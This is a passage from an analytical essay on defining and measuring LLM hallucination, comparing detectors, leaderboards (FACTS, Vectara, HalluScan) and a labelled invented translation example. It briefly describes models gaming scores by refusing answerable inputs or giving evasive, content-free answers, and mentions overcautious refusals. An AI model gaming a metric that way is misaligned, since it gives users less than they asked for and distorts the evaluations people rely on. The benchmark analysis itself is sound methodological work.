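| The supplied text | Unsupported addition | 84.80 |
| The supplied text | Omission | 70.72 |
| Itself | Contradiction | 74.48 |
| Itself | Repetition or incoherence | 89.66 |
| The facts | One wrong fact | 35.90 |
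| The facts | Several facts confused or misinterpreted | 26.87 |
| The facts | Invented person, thing or idea | 81.48 |
| The facts | Invented claim about something real | 70.48 |

These scores and the detector's 86.53 for recognizing correct responses average 66.9, but Xu and colleagues report 76.3 elsewhere in the paper for what appears to be the same measure. Small differences between categories therefore may not mean much, and the larger ones don't match the division between the two families. The detector was good at recognizing invented entities but bad at recognizing simple factual mistakes, which it often labeled correct because it lacked the relevant knowledge. On instructions, it found 88 percent of the responses that did the wrong task, but about half of the responses it put in that category belonged elsewhere.

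HAD shows that one model can learn to label both kinds of failure. It doesn't show that the two have anything in common, because Xu and colleagues trained the detector on examples of all 11 categories, and it could have learned 11 separate skills. A better test would be to train it only on factual errors and see whether it detected unmet instructions, but they didn't try this. They also have no category for refusals or blank responses.

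The inserted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, which can occur together. On a set of general requests with responses written by real models, the detector was right 79.94 percent of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o.

Xu and colleagues also gave the detector relevant passages from Wikipedia. Its F1 score rose from 81.48 to 97.99 for invented entities and from 26.87 to 52.17 for confused facts, but barely changed for single wrong facts. They report this test only for the four factual categories. Wikipedia can help a detector recognize a made-up explanation for the color of tropical seas, but not determine whether the user wanted a sum.

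## How the definition changes scores and rankings, and the case for separate reporting

Many researchers publish a single hallucination rate that combines fabrications and instruction failures, although the two often need different detectors and remedies. Which failures they include can determine which of two models looks better.

### Two invented translation systems

Suppose that two systems each translate the same 1,000 sentences. The systems and all their figures are invented for illustration.

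| Output | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Good translation | 940 | 885 |
| Translation with a fabricated detail | 30 | 10 |
| Correct translation in the wrong language | 10 | 60 |
| Copy of the source sentence | 5 | 20 |
| Refusal | 5 | 20 |
| Off-topic text with false claims | 10 | 5 |

Assume that none of the refusals gives a false excuse. Assume also that a fabricated detail is a false claim, because the translation attributes to the author something the author didn't write. The hallucination rates are then:

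| What counts as a hallucination | System A | System B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure | 60/1,000 = 6.0% | 115/1,000 = 11.5% | A |
| Every failure except refusals | 55/1,000 = 5.5% | 95/1,000 = 9.5% | A |
| Only outputs with false claims | 40/1,000 = 4.0% | 15/1,000 = 1.5% | B |
| Only outputs with false claims, after removing wrong-language, copied and refused outputs from the total | 40/980 = 4.1% | 15/900 = 1.7% | B |

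System B hallucinates almost twice as often as System A under the broad definition, but less than half as often under the false-claim definition. The disputed refusals don't affect the order. The wrong-language translations matter most, because leaving out those alone brings the rates to 5.0 percent for A and 5.5 percent for B. Leaving out the copied sentences as well lowers them to 4.5 percent for A and 3.5 percent for B, which puts B ahead.

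Changing the total has little effect in this example, but it would matter more if a system failed to translate more often. If B had refused 500 sentences and still produced 15 outputs with false claims, its rate would be 1.5 percent of all outputs and 3.0 percent of the sentences it didn't refuse. In the original example, dividing by the outputs that weren't correct, as AA-Omniscience does, gives 67 percent for A and 13 percent for B. On that measure, B could improve its score by refusing sentences it would have translated correctly, since each refusal would add to the total without adding a false claim.

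Which system is better depends on how much worse a false claim is than a failure that misleads nobody, so none of these rates is enough to choose between them. If a false claim is *w* times as bad, the total harm is 40*w* + 20 for System A and 15*w* + 100 for System B, and the two are equal when *w* is 3.2. A hospital that prints translated leaflets without checking them would probably put *w* well above 3.2 and choose B. An editor who reads both languages and checks every line might put it below 3.2 and choose A. Both need separate counts of the two kinds of failure to make this comparison.

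When Marwah and colleagues stopped counting correct answers in Devanagari as hallucinations, one model's rate fell from 0.710 to 0.470.

### Evasive answers in FACTS Grounding

A system could get a perfect score under the false-claim definition by saying very little. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe a rule that prevents this. One of their tests, FACTS Grounding v2, gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long answer, and tells the model to use only the document. They score each answer in two steps:

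1. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim makes the answer inaccurate.
2. The same judges check whether the answer sufficiently addresses the request. If it doesn't, it is "ineligible" and also counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word.

In one of their examples, a user supplies a company's financial report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this, but the reply gives none of the reasons the user asked for. Without the second step, a model that always answered this way would outrank one that gave ten detailed reasons and got one wrong.

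This rule is much less strict than the broad definition. One prompt in the test tells the model to use headed sections with exactly three bullet points in each, and then asks which famous economists the document mentions. An answer that named the economists in four bullet points would presumably still be eligible, because it addresses the request. Under Li and colleagues' definition, it would be a hallucination because it breaks one stated requirement.

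Cheng and colleagues call ineligible answers inaccurate rather than hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Grounding score, 74.2 percent, but some of the other 25.8 percent of its answers may only have been evasive. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 percent, and the main results don't show whether it made more unsupported claims than other models or more often failed to answer the question. Cheng and colleagues already calculate a score before they disqualify any answers, so they could separate the two kinds of failure with little extra work by publishing that score beside the final one.

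### Missing summaries on Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara handles non-answers in nearly the opposite way. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles to summarize, and Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals affect only the separate answer rate.

The prompt also tells the model to reply only "I am unable to summarize this text" if the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. As with AA-Omniscience, a model that declines in this way has followed its instructions. But when Vectara launched this version in late 2025, its list of the 25 models with the lowest hallucination rates left off models that had answered less than 95 percent of the time.

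An earlier version of Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard*, updated in August 2025, shows how much it matters whether refusals count. Vectara gave each model 1,000 short documents but calculated hallucination rates from only the 831 that every model had summarized.

| Model | Published hallucination rate | Answer rate | Approximate rate if refusals also counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 1.1% | 89.5% | 11.5% |
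| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 100.0% | 1.5% |

The last column, which isn't Vectara's, assumes that each model's hallucination rate on the 831 documents also applies to the other documents it summarized. The assumption hardly matters for the comparison, since Kimi-K2-Instruct's refusals alone would put its rate at 10.5 percent. The model with the lower published rate would therefore have a rate more than seven times as high under a definition that included refusals. Vectara attributes the rejections to content restrictions and reports that harmless documents sometimes contained words that set off a filter. A filter that blocks a news article is a nuisance, but a buyer would learn little about the model's summaries from having the refusal counted as a hallucination.

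Scoring only the documents that every model summarized tests all the models on the same material, so none can gain an advantage over the others by refusing hard documents. But a few overcautious models can then remove documents from every model's test, and in this case 169 were lost. Under the present rule, one model's refusals don't affect another model's score, but two models' rates may come from slightly different sets of articles.

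Neither version measures the quality of a summary. The current prompt forbids introductions, limits the summary to 20 percent of the article's length and tells the model to keep the article's tone. A model could break all three rules without affecting its hallucination rate, which depends only on consistency with the article. In the notes to the earlier version, Vectara acknowledges that copying out the whole text would produce no hallucinations, and recommends using the leaderboard alongside other tests.

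Scores can also change because the test documents change. On Vectara's old leaderboard in August 2025, GPT-5's hallucination rate was between 1.4 and 4.9 percent, depending on how much reasoning it did. On the present leaderboard, which uses longer and harder articles, Vectara reported a rate above 10 percent for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate went from 2.9 percent on the old leaderboard to 3.3 percent on the new one, the lowest there at launch. Vectara was counting much the same thing both times, so readers comparing two published rates also need to check that they come from the same documents.

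### Easy failures can hide unreliable labels

Widening the definition also affects how reliable the labels are, because some failures are much easier to label than others. On HalloMTBench, Wu and colleagues found that LLM judges agreed with experts almost perfectly on wrong-language and repetitive output but less often on invented additions. The comparison covered only cases that the judges had already flagged.

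Cheng and colleagues gave their judges a harder test, comparing them with human ratings of 320 answers to document-based requests, including answers that people had found no fault with. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers that the judge caught, out of 68 | 33 | 46 |
| Supported answers that the judge wrongly flagged, out of 252 | 42 | 69 |
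| Overall agreement with the human ratings | 75.9% | 71.6% |

A judge that approved all 320 answers would have agreed with the human ratings 78.8 percent of the time, more often than either of these judges did. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose them using a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing supported and unsupported answers. Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than half of the unsupported answers, and the human raters had accepted most of the answers it flagged.

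Suppose a judge detects every wrong-language translation, copied sentence and refusal from the two hypothetical systems, but only half of the outputs with false claims. It would detect about 93 percent of System B's failures and 67 percent of System A's. A researcher who used the broad definition and checked the judge only on System B's output could accurately report that it detects 93 percent of hallucinations, even though it misses half of the outputs with false claims, which are the failures users are least likely to notice.

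The judge's mistakes would also favor A. It would find 40 of A's 60 failures and about 108 of B's 115, giving broad rates of 4.0 and about 10.8 percent instead of the true 6.0 and 11.5 percent. A's advantage would look larger than it is because more of its failures are hard to detect. Reporting the judge's accuracy for each kind of failure would reveal this problem, which a single overall agreement figure would not show.

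### The case for separate reporting

Researchers could avoid much of this by reporting instruction-following failures separately from false or unsupported claims. This is a middle position between the broad and false-claim definitions. Under it, a report on a translation system should still count a translation into the wrong language as a failure, but not in the same total as an invented fact.

The best reason for reporting the counts separately is that readers can add them together but can't recover them from a combined total. Anyone with the first table in this section can calculate all the rates in the second. Someone who has only the broad rates of 6.0 and 11.5 percent can't work out that System B makes fewer false claims. Supporters of each definition can therefore use the same published results without first agreeing on what "hallucination" means.

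Separate counts also help people decide how to handle failures. A program can usually detect a refusal, a copied sentence or a full sentence in the wrong language, and send the source to another system. Suppose a company uses System B and passes those 100 failures to System A. If A handles them as well as it handles other sentences, it will produce about four outputs with false claims and two other failures. The total will be about 21 failures per 1,000 sentences, compared with 60 from A alone and 115 from B alone. A buyer who saw only the broad rates would have chosen A and had no reason to consider combining the systems.

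#### A real test with separate scores

Cheng and colleagues already publish separate scores in another of their tests, FACTS Multimodal, which asks models about images. For each question, people listed the essential facts a good answer should contain, along with other relevant facts. An LLM judge checks whether the answer covers the essential facts, and separately whether anything in it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

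| Model | No contradiction | Covers the essential facts | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 58.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 40.1% |
| Grok 4 | 32.0% | 57.8% | 25.7% |

Of the 15 models tested, a different one leads each column. The gaps at the top are too small to mean much, but the difference between the Gemini and GPT models is larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro more often included what the user needed, and GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions. Their combined scores differ by less than the margin of error, so someone who saw only the last column might think the two were interchangeable. These models are from 2025, and the comparison is weak evidence about their successors.

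Leaving out an essential fact isn't always a failure to follow an instruction, but it is close to the omissions that Hao and colleagues count as intent hallucinations. One of Cheng and colleagues' examples shows why it helps to score omissions separately from false claims. A model's description of a mural of the alphabet did what the user asked and covered all four essential facts, but it falsely said the artist's name was in white on the mural, when the name was in black below the mural.

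#### Where existing taxonomies draw the line

Some researchers already use categories that would make separate reporting possible. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang et al., *Computational Linguistics*, December 2025) distinguishes conflict with the instruction from conflict with the supplied text. Counting the two separately would provide most of what the middle position requires.

Zhang and colleagues also leave several failures out of hallucination altogether. They give these examples:

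- Ambiguity: a user asks for the capital of France, and the model replies that it is the capital of a European country.
- Incompleteness: a user asks how to replace a flat tire, and the model announces four steps but gives only the first two.
- Under-informativeness: a user asks about the most popular task in language research in 2022, and the model replies that it doesn't know and suggests a search engine.

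They explain that an ambiguous answer fails to give the user the information they need, whereas a false one can give them a misconception. This is a good reason to separate the two, and it applies equally well to a translation in the wrong language. But the separation makes their category of conflict with the instruction harder to apply, because the answer about the tire doesn't do what the user asked, yet they treat it as merely incomplete. Perhaps they mean that an answer conflicts with an instruction only if it does something different from what the user asked, not if it does too little. Under that rule, an answer in the wrong language is a hallucination and half of a correct answer isn't, whereas Li and colleagues would count both.

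Cherif's *HalluScan* (May 2026) divides hallucination more explicitly, making instruction hallucination a third category beside factuality and faithfulness. This category covers failures such as using the wrong format, ignoring a length limit, including prohibited content or answering only part of a question. The paper uses the word "hallucination" for all three categories, so a researcher can report instruction failures separately without taking a position on whether the word should apply to them.

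However, the categories haven't yet led to separate scores. *HalluScan* compares six detection methods on 600 responses from four small models, and reports its main results by method, model and subject area. The best method, which had the model evaluate its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.688, where 0.5 is chance. Three of the six methods tended to give correct responses higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones. These results don't separate the three categories, so they can't show whether a method that is poor at finding false claims is any better at finding ignored instructions. A developer would need to know this before using one detector for both.

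### The appeal of a single number

The usual objection to separate reporting is that people want one number. A buyer comparing 20 models doesn't want to study five columns for each, and a developer needs some way to decide whether a new version is better than the last. Cheng and colleagues consider the separate results of their four tests the most informative, but they also publish the average so that people can compare models easily.

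The leaderboard shows both the value and the drawback of a single average score. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, at 68.8 percent, mainly because it did very well on factual recall and on questions that required a search tool. But it came fourth on Grounding, more than five points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. For someone choosing a model to summarize contracts, the Grounding score would have been more useful than the average. The leaderboard lists the average and the separate scores in the same table, so readers can use both.

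A single number also needs a rule for combining its parts, and that rule can be poor. The broad definition weights every failure equally. More elaborate formulas don't necessarily help. *HalluScan* introduces a score that combines factual accuracy, coherence and the fabrication rate. When Cherif tested it on held-out validation data, its correlation with what it was supposed to track was 0.103, so it accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation. In the example of the two translation systems, by contrast, the weight of 3.2 is explicit, and a reader who disagrees with it can use another.

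A more serious problem with separate reporting is that small categories produce unreliable comparisons. System A had ten off-topic outputs and System B had five, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between 40 and 15 outputs with false claims. Dividing failures into 11 categories, as Xu and colleagues do, may help a developer find the cause of a problem, but most comparisons between models would then need very large samples. More categories also give companies more chances to advertise whichever figure makes their model look best. Two or three main counts that everyone publishes would be more useful for rankings, with finer divisions available to those who want them.

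### Outputs that fail in two ways

Some outputs belong in both classes. The off-topic texts in the invented example don't translate the source, and they also contain false claims. A model can translate a sentence into the wrong language and add a detail that isn't in the source, or answer the wrong question incorrectly.

In FACTS Multimodal, the published figures imply that about 20 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, and about the same share of GPT-5's, both missed essential facts and contained a contradiction. Often one mistake causes both failures. For example, when a user asked for the genus of a butterfly, the model named the wrong one, which both omitted the essential fact and contradicted it. Adding the two failure rates would count that mistake twice.

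Researchers can avoid double counting by giving one class priority, but this hides some failures. Wu and colleagues limit Source Detachment, their class for invented additions and repetition, to output that otherwise follows the instruction, for example by using the correct language. A translation that is in the wrong language and also contains an invention therefore counts only as wrong-language output. A count of invented additions would then be too low for any system that often used the wrong language.

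A better method is to ask two separate questions about every output: did it do the task, and did it contain a false claim? Suppose, in a variation on the invented example, that six of System B's 60 wrong-language translations also contain a fabricated detail. The results would be:

| | No false claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Did the requested task | 885 | 10 |
| Did not do the requested task | 94 | 11 |

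Every output appears once. The broad total is still 115, the total with false claims is now 21, and the 11 outputs that failed in both ways are visible. The judges can also have separate instructions and a separate accuracy figure for each question.

The two questions need careful wording, because an instruction can forbid unsupported claims. Vectara tells models to summarize "using only the information in the given passage", so every unsupported claim in a summary breaks an instruction, and Vectara describes this as a failure to follow instructions. If a grader counted every such claim as an instruction failure, the upper right-hand box would always be empty, and the instruction-failure count would include every hallucination.

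A designer can prevent this by leaving any instruction about sources out of the first question. Cheng and colleagues do roughly this in FACTS Grounding, where every prompt tells the model to rely only on the document. They judge separately whether the claims are supported and whether the answer addresses the request, so an answer that addresses the request can still fail because of an unsupported claim.
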